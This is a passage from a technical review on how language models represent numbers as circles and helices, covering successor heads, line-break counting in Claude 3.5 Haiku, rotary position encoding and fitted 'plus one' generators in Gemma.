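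A perfect list of cases and a perfect rotation give the same outputs for whole numbers, so telling them apart requires activations that no whole number produces. For example, an experimenter could halve the length of the starting hour's vector in the plane of period 5. An exact product would then give a vector half as long at the same angle, whereas the gates could change the relative lengths of the vectors being added, and therefore the angle of their sum.

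### From fourteen to February

Feucht and colleagues do not explain how the later layers convert 14 to February. These layers can't simply read the month from one of the base-10 circles, because February corresponds to the totals 2, 14 and 26, which end in different digits and leave different remainders after division by 5. The totals share only one property on these circles, which is that they are even.

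The errors suggest that the conversion is not an exact division by 12 either. For months, accuracy is 100% when the total is at most 12, 68.1% in the second cycle and 30.8% in the third. The errors are also regular, with probability shifting to months at a fixed distance from the right one. A learned list of correspondences that is less reliable for larger totals would produce this decline, and a subtraction of 12 that often fails the second time might too. A rotation with period 12 would not get less accurate with each cycle if the model represented the total equally well in all of them.

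A later training experiment makes the gap clearer. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the questions to durations of up to 95 months, on which Llama scored 36.3%. They then trained a small set of additional weights only to move the model's layer 18 representations of the starting month and the duration closer to ideal positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. This training never used the correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as after ordinary training on the answers (71.9%). Both methods used only training questions with totals up to 24.

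This result is weaker support for the circles than it first appears. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved circle coordinates into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training towards better circles must therefore have changed something else that matters more. The conversion to months is a plausible candidate, because the original model often has the right total already, and cleaner inputs would not help it convert that total to a month.

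The detailed evidence for this mechanism comes from one model and mostly from one phrasing of the question. Llama's accuracy on months falls from 81% to 19% when the question is about when a pregnant woman will give birth. The 28 neurons still matter for other wordings, though, since removing them lowered accuracy on a rephrased weekday question from 95% to 50%.

Feucht and colleagues also tested only questions that count forward. Every step in a group has an inverse, so a module that rotates the circles should be able to answer "four months before July" by rotating them the other way, while a set of cases learned for forward counting would not automatically cover backward questions. Running the same interchange interventions on backward questions would show whether layer 18 uses these neurons for subtraction, and whether its intermediate result for "four months before February" is −2 or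 10.

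## Attention heads that shift a number by a fixed step

A single matrix in a network's weights could add a constant, for example by taking each day of the week to the next. Adding a variable amount, such as the duration in a calendar question, requires a transformation that depends on the input. A learned group element should therefore be easiest to find in fixed steps.

An attention head could shift a number by a fixed step through either of two matrices. When the head at position i attends to position j, the query-key matrix W_QK determines the score xᵢᵀW_QK xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two positions. A shift in W_QK would make the head compare one number with a shifted version of another. The head converts its scores for all available positions into weights that add up to 1, and its output is the weighted sum of the vectors W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV is the output-value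 matrix. A shift in W_OV would therefore change a number as the head copies it. Researchers have found a candidate for each kind of shift.

### From Monday to Tuesday

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) describes attention heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next item. To test a head, Gould and colleagues take the embedding of a token such as "Monday", pass it through the first MLP, multiply the result by the head's W_OV, and convert the product directly to logits. The head passes for this token if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. They ran the test on the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, their abbreviations, and letters. Sunday had to lead to Monday, and December to January. They call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half of all these tokens.

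Gould et al. found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, although some models, such as GPT-2 Large, have none. Most of their experiments use one head in Pythia-1.4B, which passes the successor test for eight times as many tokens as the model's next-best head.

This head itself seems to advance an item to the next one. When the researchers decoded the activations just after the first MLP, before the head acts, the next item ranked first less than 1% of the time. In all 64 passages with numbered lists that they collected, this head contributed more to the correct next number than any other head. But it also helps predict acronyms, so its W_OV does more than advance lists.

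### Ten features for the last digit

Gould and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the first MLP to see what the head uses as input. For each number, they identified the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature. On average, the most common feature for a given last digit was the top feature for 58.5% of the numbers ending in that digit. This gave ten features, f₀ to f₉, one per digit. When they applied the head to fᵢ alone, the numbers ending in the digit after i got high logits.

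A linear probe for the last digit, trained only on numerals, learned directions similar to the features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71. It was also right for 94 of 102 number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days. For example, it assigned "February" and "twelve" to the digit 2.

The modulo-10 probe placed 10 of the 12 months correctly, while a probe for remainders modulo 12 placed only 8. The modulo-12 probe should have done at least as well if the head rotated months on a circle of period 12 that they share with the numbers. A modulo-7 probe got all seven days wrong. These probes were fitted to numbers, so days and months could still have circles of their own, but the code they share with numbers is mainly decimal, as Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama.

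Gould and colleagues then removed f₅ from the activation for "fifth" and added the same amount of f₇, which should make it act like "seventh". The head then produced "eighth", as expected. They repeated this for many other tokens and digits. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, where the edit had to be twice as large.

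Edits towards a smaller digit mostly failed. For the numbers 20 to 29, two thirds of these edits gave a result that was ten too high. This seems to be because the head favours all later items over earlier ones, while the ten features have no such bias. The head must therefore use other information about size. A circle of digits can't provide this information, because seven steps forward lead to the same place as three steps back.

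The edits also failed for days and letters. Successor heads can advance days, so they must use other directions to do it. One matrix can contain several unrelated maps if each acts on different directions, so a head that advances eight kinds of list doesn't have to contain one general "plus one" operation.

A stricter test separates an item's position in a list from the list it belongs to. Gould and colleagues trained two projections, one for each, that add up to the identity matrix. They then combined the position from one token with the list from another, for instance building "March" from "third" and "January". The combined vectors decoded to the intended token for every held-out pair, and after the head acted on them, they decoded to the correct next item 90% of the time. That figure fell to 12.5% when the position came from a Roman numeral, a kind of token not used to train the projections.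 The separation is therefore good but incomplete, and whatever remains of the original list affects the step.

### Is the head's matrix a rotation?

Gould and colleagues did not test whether W_OV acts as a rotation. The head's input and output encode numbers differently, so the vector that encodes "3" after the first MLP differs from the one that makes the model predict "3". The researchers trained a separate linear map, P, to translate the first encoding into the second, and it worked for 97.4% of held-out tokens. A rotation maps a space to itself, so a test would have to check whether W_OV is close to PM, where M advances the digits within the first encoding.

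W_OV comes from the trained weights, so finding that it advances the digits is a discovery about the model. As with the calendar, a matrix fitted to cycle the ten features would show little. For M to be a rotation, the inner products of the features must also depend only on the difference between their digits, and the head must preserve the features' lengths. One could calculate both properties from the weights.

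One could also translate the head's output back into the first code and apply W_OV again. Two applications should turn 3 into 5, and ten should restore the original last digit.

### Counting characters in a line

The second candidate comes from predicting line breaks in text with a limited line width. Language models often see such text in training, for example in emails, source code and court rulings. The model must predict a line break when the next word would not fit, although its input tokens do not include their character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model usually broke lines correctly from the third line on.

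The model has to keep track of the character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts this count very well (R² = 0.985), but the model represents it along a curve rather than a straight line. Averaging the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 gives a curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance and looks like a helix in the first three. Ten sparse features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, with two or three active at a time. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The stretches become wider as the count grows.

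The model produces this curve by adding the outputs of several attention heads in the first layer, rather than by taking one step per character. These heads estimate the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at an average of about four characters per token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but their sum is curved. Heads in the next layer refine the curve. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the count from the outputs of five heads in the first layer with an R² of 0.93, and from eleven heads in the first two layers with an R² of 0.97.

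### How a head detects the end of the line

The model stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a second curve of the same kind. To compute how much room is left, it has to compare the width k with the current count i. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that make this comparison in their attention scores.

An idealised version with one circle shows how this works. Place count i at the angle wi and width k at the angle wk, and let W_QK contain a fixed rotation by wε. The score is then

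cos(w(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters are left. Suppose one character is a turn of 2.4° and ε is 8. A count of 42 lies at 100.8°, and the head's fixed turn of 19.2° takes it to 120°, which is the angle for a width of 50. A count of 80 lines up with a width of 88 in the same way, so one matrix works for all line widths.

This method would fail if the count lay along a single dimension. A linear map could only rescale the count, so the score would be proportional to the product of count and width. It would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

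As in modular addition, more circles make the peak sharper. For a width of 50 and a count of 30, the score above is still 0.88 with one circle. Adding two circles that turn two and three times as fast lowers the average score over the three to 0.49, while the best match still scores 1. Three such circles fit in six dimensions.

The matrices in Claude 3.5 Haiku come close to this ideal. Gurnee and colleagues trained one probe vector for each count and one for each width. In the residual stream, count and width vectors are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is still only about 0.25. After multiplication by the query and key matrices of a boundary head, the highest similarities are almost 1 and occur where the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore aligns the two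 curves and shifts one along the other.

The fixed matrix supplies the constant ε, and the attention score compares the two variable numbers by multiplying two vectors. Unlike the Clock algorithm, this computation does not build a rotation from one of its inputs.

### Why one head is not enough

An attention score is a single number, so a boundary head can indicate only how close the text is to one distance from the end of the line. One head responds similarly with 5 and 17 characters left, presumably because these distances lie on either side of its peak. Gurnee and colleagues found three boundary heads with different offsets in one layer, and similar groups in other layers. In the group they examined most closely, one head's output changes most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 characters left, another's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost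 on a line, but the sum of the three is a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced.

The offsets differ in sign. In another comparison of three heads, one leaves equal counts and widths aligned, another shifts the count towards larger widths, and the third shifts it towards smaller ones. One would expect this if the heads contained different elements of one group, including the identity and steps in both directions. One could check this by testing whether the shift from the first head to the second, combined with the shift from the second to the third, equals the shift from the first to the third.

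Near the end of the network, the model combines the distance left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from averages, and on real text it distinguished places with and without a line break fairly well (the area under the ROC curve was 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing).

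### Why the curve can slide along itself

For most curved arrangements of points, no linear map moves every point to its neighbour. The count curve is an exception, and Gurnee and colleagues explain why using the circulant matrices from the calendar example. Suppose a model needs vectors for n points on a circle, with each vector similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. The matrix of their inner products, X, is circulant. The model could reproduce X exactly with n dimensions, but with fewer, the best approximation keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the lowest-frequency waves.

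Let S be the matrix that moves every point one place along the circle. Because X is circulant, SXSᵀ = X, so S maps each eigenspace of X to itself. S therefore still moves each point one place after the other eigenvectors are dropped, and it does this by rotating each remaining Fourier plane.

Leaving out the fast waves also makes the similarity between vectors oscillate with the distance between their numbers. Vectors for nearby numbers are similar, those for numbers further apart have negative similarity, and beyond that the similarity becomes positive again. The count vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku have this pattern. Fourier components also explain nearly as much of the variance of the count curve as the same number of principal components, with a gap of at most 10%.

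The fit cannot be exact, because the features widen as the count grows. A difference of five characters changes the activation less at a count of 120 than at 20, so the inner products depend on the counts themselves as well as their difference, and no length-preserving map can shift the whole curve exactly. The approximation holds only over the range of line lengths that occur in text.

### Interventions on the count

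Removing the count directions from an early layer greatly increased the loss at line breaks and had little effect elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count directly in a prompt whose last line has 42 characters and no room for the next word, "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for the true count at the last two tokens in three early layers, and added the average for another count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. A similar exchange in the two dimensions for the remaining distance also worked.

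Their account of how the model counts also led to a way to disrupt the counting. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in files that record code changes they attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line's length, drew these heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

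These experiments change the inputs and outputs of the boundary heads, but not the shift itself. One could test the shift directly by rotating a head's query-key matrix by a further two characters and checking whether its attention peaks two characters earlier in the line. Because the heads work together, changing where the model breaks the line would probably require changing all of them.

### The count in other models

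T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study using open models and 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It projected the average activation for each count onto the first two principal components and measured how far the point turned from one count to the next.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the count probe | Average turn per character | Steps in the main direction |
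|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 1.94° | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 1.90° | 97.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 1.76° | 80.0% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 1.82° | 57.7% |

Llama's curve turns in a consistent direction but probably not at a constant rate. A straight line fitted to its angles gives a full turn every 154.7 characters, or 2.33° per character, more than the average of 1.94°. The fitted period is also close to 150 characters, the width at which all the lines were wrapped, so the data are not enough to tell whether the period is a property of the model or depends on the range of counts analyzed.

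A regular rotation isn't closely tied to performance. Gemma 2 9B has a less regular curve than Qwen3-8B but predicted more line breaks correctly (77.9% compared with 62.5%). The GPT-2 models got at most 19.7% right. T-Tech did not look for boundary heads, so these results are evidence for the shape of the count but not for the mechanism that compares it with the line width.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues removed the three directions that contain most of the model's count curve at layer 5, which sharply increased the error in the position of line breaks. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. They also trained the model to bring its counts closer to an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training. But copying the improved helix into the original model only reduced the error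 to 12.9. As in their month experiment, most of the benefit came from changes outside the targeted shape.

Models may also use this comparison in other tasks. Todd and colleagues mention a 2026 study of a countdown task by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, and describe the helical circuitry for that task as similar to the circuitry for line breaks. Two of these three researchers also led the original line-break study, so the countdown study is not a fully independent replication.

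### A rotation that engineers built in

In rotary position encoding, a common way to give transformers information about word order, the rotation is part of the design. Before a head compares a query vector q at position i with a key vector k at position j, the network rotates each by an angle proportional to its position. In two dimensions, the score is

(R(iω)q)ᵀ(R(jω)k) = qᵀR(−iω)R(jω)k = qᵀR((j − i)ω)k.

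The first step holds because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and the second because the angles of successive rotations add. The score therefore depends on the two positions only through their difference. If ω is 10°, tokens at positions 12 and 9 have a relative turn of −30°, and so do tokens at positions 512 and 509. Full-sized queries and keys consist of many such planes, each with its own ω.

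*Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) describes this as a group action with an infinitesimal generator. Position n acts through the matrix G(n) = exp(nL), where L contains a block ωJ for each plane, and the identity above follows from G(n + m) = G(n)G(m). The paper also shows that ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens, has the same structure with a different generator, A. Because A² = 0, exp(nA) = I + nA, which is the same kind of matrix that moves a number along the axis of a helix.

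If q lies at the angle α and k at β, the rotary score is ‖q‖‖k‖cos(β − α + (j − i)ω). This has the same form as the score of an ideal boundary head, with β − α as the offset. Training can adjust α and β, so a head can learn to prefer tokens a certain distance back, but the rotation by position is fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not get its character count from this rotation, which depends on token positions and not on the number of characters, so training had to produce both the count curve and the offset.

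### Geometry, equivariance and mechanism

Only the built-in rotation satisfies all three claims exactly. Successor heads provide the most direct evidence for a fixed "plus one" in the weights, but nobody has measured whether their features form a circle. The boundary heads are the best example of a learned shift along a curve, although the curve's uneven spacing limits how well they fit the description.

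| Case | Geometry | Equivariance | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor heads | Ten digit features, circle not tested | Partial: good for numbers, weaker for months, fails for days and letters | Supported for the step to the next item, not for a rotation |
| Boundary heads | Helix-like curve, close to a few Fourier planes | Approximate, over ordinary line lengths | Well supported by weights and interventions, but no test that changes the offset |
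| Rotary position encoding | Exact, in the queries and keys | Exact, for every position | Built in, not learned |

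## Describing number features by a generator

Engineers built an infinitesimal generator into rotary position encoding, but for a learned feature, researchers have to fit the generator to the network's activations. The methods for this come from work on images and video, and Juan and colleagues have tried similar methods on a language model's representations of numbers.

### Learning how images move

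Each frame of a video is a vector x with one entry per pixel. A transport-operator model assumes that this vector changes according to

dx/dt = Ax,

with the same matrix A at every moment. The solution is x(t) = exp(tA)x(0), so A describes large movements as well as small ones. To fit the model, researchers look for a matrix A, and a distance t for each pair of frames, such that exp(tA) carries the earlier frame as close as possible to the later one.

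Most videos contain more than one kind of movement. Ancelin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MANGO*, describe the usual extension, in which A is a weighted sum c₁A₁ + … + c_M A_M. All the data share the matrices, but each pair of points x and x̃ has its own weights. The fit minimises

½‖x̃ − exp(Σ cₘAₘ)x‖² + (γ/2) Σ ‖Aₘ‖² + ζ Σ |cₘ|.

The first term is the prediction error. The term with γ shrinks matrices that aren't needed to fit the data, and the term with ζ pushes most weights to zero, so each movement uses only a few matrices. In their version, Ancelin and colleagues give each matrix a separate block of coordinates, so rotating a handwritten digit does not interfere with thickening its strokes.

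Several early models replaced exp(tA) with I + tA, which is accurate only for small steps. For one step on a circle of period 10, which should be a turn of 36°, the approximation turns the vector by only 32.1° and makes it 18% longer. After ten steps, the vector is more than five times its original length. Culpepper and Olshausen (2009) used the full exponential, but they had to recompute the eigenvectors of the combined matrix for every pair of frames.

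Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010), in *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, avoided this by storing each matrix as its eigenvectors U and a diagonal matrix Λ of eigenvalues. Then exp(tA) = U exp(tΛ)U⁻¹, and exp(tΛ) requires only the exponentials of single numbers. For patches of 11 by 11 pixels, computing a gradient then takes on the order of a hundred thousand operations instead of three trillion. They also applied different transformations one after another instead of adding the matrices, so the result depends on the order, and the combined transformations usually no longer form a group. On natural video, the learned operators described the changes between frames better than a model that only shifts the picture.

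Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Images with Lie Group Transformations and Sparse Coding*, separated the moving shape from its movement. With a single kind of movement, their model of an image is

W R(s) Wᵀ Φα + noise.

Φ is a dictionary of shapes, and α is a sparse code, a list of mostly zero coefficients that selects a few of them. The number s is how far the shape has moved. R(s) consists of 2×2 rotation blocks, and block l turns by ω_l s, where ω_l is a whole number. The columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors, and they are the pixel patterns that span the planes in which the blocks rotate. The image is therefore a group element applied to a sparse code. Without labels, the model recovered both the handwritten digits in its training images and the transformations that Chau and colleagues had applied to them.

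The rotation blocks follow from assuming that the transformations commute, eventually return to the start, and connect continuously to the identity. These assumptions exclude rotations in three dimensions, which do not commute, and reflections. Chau and colleagues found that their model could still approximate many transformations that violate the assumptions.

### One block per period

The same form gives a generator for numbers. Let W have two perpendicular unit columns for each Fourier plane, and let B be the matrix with the blocks (2π/T₁)J, (2π/T₂)J and so on along its diagonal, where J is the quarter turn. The generator is

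A = W B Wᵀ.

The matrix exp(tA) rotates each plane by 360° × t/T, where T is the plane's period, and leaves every direction outside the planes unchanged. Its eigenvalues are cos(2πt/T) ± i sin(2πt/T) for each plane and 1 for each unchanged direction.

With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, a step of t = 3 turns the planes by 540°, 216°, 108° and 10.8°. The number 17 lies at 180°, 144°, 252° and 61.2°, so the step moves it to 720°, 360°, 360° and 72°, which are the angles of 20. In the notation of Chau and colleagues, s is 2πa/100 for the number a, and the four whole-number frequencies are 50, 20, 10 and 1.

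Two parts of the helix do not fit this form. One is the linear coordinate, which never returns to its start and so needs the separate translation block described earlier. That block lacks a full set of eigenvectors, so the method of Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues cannot handle it either. They mention the same limitation for a picture that slides out of its frame.

The other exception is the feature for odd and even numbers, which takes up only one dimension. Adding one flips the sign in that dimension, so Todd and colleagues trained only the cosine direction for this period. A sign flip in one dimension has no infinitesimal generator, because the exponential of a real number is never negative. The 2×2 block rotates from odd to even only by passing through a second direction, in which every whole number has a value of zero.

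A generator can also help find an unknown step. Suppose we have the activations for 17 and 42 and want to recover t = 25. The prediction error is lowest there, but it also has local minima near 15 and 35, where the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 all match, so a search that only moves toward lower error can stop at the wrong step. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues solved this problem for images by averaging exp(tA) over a range of steps with standard deviation σ. In a rotation plane, averaging multiplies the radius by exp(−½(2πσ/T)²). With σ = 2, the circle of period 100 keeps 99% of its radius, period 10 keeps 45%, period 5 keeps 4%, and period 2 keeps almost none. A search that starts with a large σ and reduces it finds the approximate size of the step before its last digit.

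### Testing "plus one" in Gemma

Juan and colleagues looked for a matrix that adds one in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that reads images and text. They gave the model additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either typed or drawn in a picture, for four formats in total. For each format, they trained a 22-dimensional causal subspace at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. Swapping two problems' activations within this subspace made the model write the other problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

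They averaged the coordinates for each answer y and moved the four sets of averages into shared coordinates. Let u(y) be the resulting point. Using typed additions only, they searched for the orthogonal matrix G that minimises

Σ ‖u(y + 1) − G u(y)‖²,

and kept the test numbers out of this sum. They then checked whether the average closest to G u(y) was the one for y + 1.

| Format | Correct successor for the test numbers |
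|---|---|
| Typed addition | 66.7% |
| Typed subtraction | 70.0% |
| Addition in a picture | 65.0% |
| Subtraction in a picture | 68.3% |

Leaving the points where they were almost never gave the right answer, and neither did a random orthogonal matrix.

This is much better evidence than an exact fit by a cycling map, because G has little freedom. An orthogonal 22×22 matrix has 231 free parameters, while even 50 pairs of neighbouring numbers would impose 1,100 equations. The matrix also has to work for numbers that were not used to fit it.

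The agreement between the four formats is weaker evidence than it seems, because the shared coordinates already bring the averages for the same number close together. Their mean cosine similarity is 0.95 for numbers that Juan and colleagues left out of the alignment, so a matrix that works for typed additions will work almost automatically for the other formats. The test numbers were not used to fit G, but the causal subspaces had been trained on all the numbers. The percentages are all multiples of one sixtieth, so the differences between formats may come from only a few cases.

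G became less accurate when Juan and colleagues applied it repeatedly to make larger shifts. They also applied it inside the running model and measured how often every digit of y + 1 was among the model's five highest-scoring tokens, given the correct preceding digits. G raised this share from 75.8% to 88.7%, but the model wrote y + 1 in full in only 9.5% of cases. Juan and colleagues therefore interpret G as a local regularity in how the model arranges numbers, not as evidence that the model does arithmetic by repeatedly applying a linear "plus one".

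The gap between 66.7% and 9.5% may be related to Gemma writing an answer one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues split the 22 dimensions into nine that line up with the output vectors for the ten digits and thirteen that are perpendicular to all those vectors. Replacing only the nine with values from another answer made the model write that answer's first digit with a probability of 94.7%, compared with 14.0% for replacing only the thirteen. The thirteen affect the next digit. When their values came from an answer with the same first digit but a different second digit, the model then preferred that second digit in 77.6% of cases.

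Adding one to 52 should therefore leave the nine digit directions almost unchanged, while adding one to 59 should move them from "5" to "6". No fixed rotation of these directions alone can do both, and Levy and Geva's tens-digit circle has the same problem. If this is what limits G, a matrix fitted only to the other thirteen dimensions should stay more accurate when applied repeatedly.

The Fourier planes of the previous subsection also describe Gemma poorly. Juan and colleagues recovered 23% of the causal effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The 23% came from the 11 of the subspace's 22 directions that align best with Fourier planes. The other 11 produced 7%, so most of the effect appears only when all 22 change together. Moving an activation to a chosen number's position in the Fourier planes made that number the top answer in 52% of cases in Llama but in about 5% in Gemma,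 which is close to chance.

Gemma's activations still show a clear circle of period 10 from about layer 35 on. A generator with one block per decimal period would describe that circle well but miss most of what determines the answer. G is more flexible because the fit chooses its planes and angles. Like every orthogonal matrix, it splits the space into planes that it rotates and lines that it leaves fixed or flips. Its eigenvalues would show whether the angles are the 36°, 72° and 180° implied by the decimal periods.

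### Changing the format without changing the number

The same study also contains a different kind of rotation, which is easy to confuse with "plus one". Juan and colleagues asked whether typed and drawn problems use the same directions for numbers. With the operation unchanged, a subspace from one format reused in the other had on average 53.2% of the effect of the subspace trained for the second format. A fitted rotation Q between the two sets of coordinates raised this to 71.8%, and a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale α raised it to 91.4%. From text to pictures, α was about 0.65, so numbers lie closer together when the problem is in a picture.

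Q takes the change from 52 to 71 in a typed problem to the change from 52 to 71 in a drawn one. The numbers stay the same, and only the directions that encode them differ. G stays within one set of coordinates and takes 52 to 53. If G is "plus one" for typed problems, then for drawn ones it becomes

(αQ) G (αQ)⁻¹ = QGQᵀ.

The scale cancels, and the eigenvalues are the same as those of G. So Q converts between two representations and does not represent adding one to a number.

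These maps can also be composed. Some pairs of formats differ in both the input and the operation, such as typed addition and drawn subtraction. Averaged over these pairs, composing maps through an intermediate format recovered 79.9% of the effect, almost the same as maps fitted directly (80.7%). This tests composition only for changes of format, and doesn't show whether taking a step of size one twice is equivalent to taking a single step of size two.

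### Generators, curves and Fourier fits

A generator needs far fewer values than a table. In Gemma's 22 dimensions, a table of positions for 100 numbers contains 2,200 values, while a generator made up of an orthogonal matrix and one starting point needs 253. A Fourier fit with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 needs only 198, because it uses nine vectors (a constant and two for each period). But unlike the Fourier fit, the generator doesn't require choosing the periods in advance.

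A generator and a Fourier fit describe the positions of the numbers in the same form. If x₀ is the activation for 0 and A is the generator, the position of the number a is exp(aA)x₀, which is a constant plus a cosine and a sine of 2πa/T in each plane, where T is that plane's period. A Fourier fit with these periods can produce every such curve. The generator also requires each curve to be a circle rather than an ellipse, so it can place an unseen number more accurately only if that condition holds and prevents overfitting.

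A smooth curve through the known points, like the one Wurgaft and colleagues drew through the weekdays, requires fewer assumptions than a generator. The table compares what each description predicts.

| Description | A number left out of the fit | A number beyond the fitted range | A point off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of positions | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Smooth curve through the points | Between its neighbours | No prediction | No prediction |
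| Fourier fit with fixed periods | From the formula | From the formula | No prediction |
| Generator | One step from a neighbour | By repeated steps | Turns with the rest of the plane |

For the left-out numbers, it would be useful to compare G with a smooth curve fitted to the same training numbers. The identity and random matrices are weak baselines, because activations for neighbouring numbers are similar and a curve can exploit this too. Beyond the fitted range, a generator and a Fourier fit make the same errors. If the periods all divide 100, both place 117 at the same point as 17, which GPT-J's jump at 100 suggests is wrong.

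The descriptions also differ a little under composition, which tests whether ten steps of one equal one step of ten. A Fourier fit always passes because of the angle-addition formulas for sines and cosines, but a matrix fitted only to steps of one can fail because small errors in its angles add up.

The last column of the table contains the one prediction that belongs to the generator alone. In the model of Chau and colleagues, the transformation moves the whole image. Carried over to language, the activation for the number a in context c would be exp(aA)x_c, where x_c contains everything else the sentence contributes. The difference between two contexts c and d is then

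exp(aA)(x_c − x_d),

which turns as the number grows. If the activation is instead a sum v_a + u_c, the difference is u_c − u_d for every number. The two models agree outside the Fourier planes, where exp(aA) changes nothing, and disagree inside them.

For weekdays, the context shifts that Gupta and colleagues measured favour the sum. A generator still fits if each context's average is subtracted first, but this removes exactly the part on which the two models differ. For numbers, one could put 17 and 18 into many sentences and check whether the shift due to the sentence turns by 36° in the plane of period 10 when 17 is replaced by 18. This would be a better use of the generator than fitting it to average positions again.

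### Adding a full turn

As with the months, whole-number steps do not determine the infinitesimal generator, because adding a full turn to each step leaves its result unchanged. With several circles, this ambiguity arises separately in each plane. Even if we allow at most one extra turn per step in either direction, the four periods give 3⁴ = 81 generators that agree on all whole numbers.

A Fourier fit has the same problem, because a wave with period 10/11 matches a wave with period 10 at every whole number. The usual remedy is to choose the smallest turn, which assumes that the activation changes as slowly as possible between data points. This rule does not determine the direction for period 2, where turns of +180° and −180° are equally small.

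This ambiguity appears in trained networks. In *BRo-JEPA*, Jha, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network that performs addition modulo 10 by rotating 32 planes through learned angles. The angles started at random values and settled on multiples of 36°, and the multiple each plane reached depended on its starting angle. One run ended with 13 different angles. Multiples of 36° give only ten distinct rotations, so some of the 13 angles must differ only by full turns.

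Choosing between generators requires data for values between the whole numbers. Weekdays cannot provide it if Llama treats the days as seven separate states, as the steering experiments suggest, because there is then no activation to compare with a half-day step. Numbers are more promising because fractional values such as "17.5" occur in text. However, the model reads "17.5" as several tokens, so an experimenter would first have to find where it stores the complete value.

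### Rotations depend on the coordinates

Whether a step is a rotation depends on how one measures lengths and angles. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that any claim about activations should state which changes of coordinates leave it true. The group in their title acts on coordinates, not on concepts such as numbers. In their classification, any invertible linear change preserves the span of a set of vectors and the number of independent directions. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, perpendicularity and cosine similarity, and rescaling changes distances.

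The eigenvalues of a step are on the safe side of this division. If B is an invertible change of coordinates, the matrix G becomes BGB⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. For example, doubling the second coordinate turns the rotation by 36°,

[[0.809, −0.588], [0.588, 0.809]], into [[0.809, −0.294], [1.176, 0.809]].

The new matrix moves points around an ellipse and is no longer orthogonal, but both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.809 ± 0.588i. Either one returns every point to its start after ten steps.

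Conversely, any matrix M with Mⁿ = I is orthogonal for a suitable inner product. One can define

⟨x, y⟩_M = Σₖ (Mᵏx) · (Mᵏy), with k from 0 to n − 1.

Replacing x and y by Mx and My only cycles the terms of the sum, so M preserves this inner product. Even the matrix [[0, 0.1], [10, 0]], which stretches one direction tenfold, is orthogonal under an inner product built this way. Calling a cyclic step a rotation is therefore informative only if we choose the inner product independently of the step. Juan and colleagues use the one given by the ordinary coordinates of the residual stream.

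These coordinates are a reasonable choice, but their fit imposed orthogonality, so it is not a result. Fitting an unrestricted matrix would be more informative. If its eigenvalues had magnitudes close to 1 and angles matching known periods, that would be a finding about the model that holds in any coordinates. The direction of a turn is less informative, because reflecting a plane reverses every turn in it, and rotations by 36° and −36° have the same two eigenvalues. For the same reason, Todd and colleagues had to rotate or reflect their ideal circles to match the model's before using them.

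Some angles inside attention heads are meaningless. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix Λ and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of Λ leaves the attention scores unchanged, but can completely change the angles between the head's query vectors. Rotary encoding restricts the choice of Λ without removing the problem. This affects the evidence on boundary heads in the line-break study, because the cosine similarities after multiplication by the query and key matrices depend on Λ. Since the scores do not, it is safest to measure a shift of one curve along the other as a shift in the position where the score peaks.

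### Networks with a built-in generator

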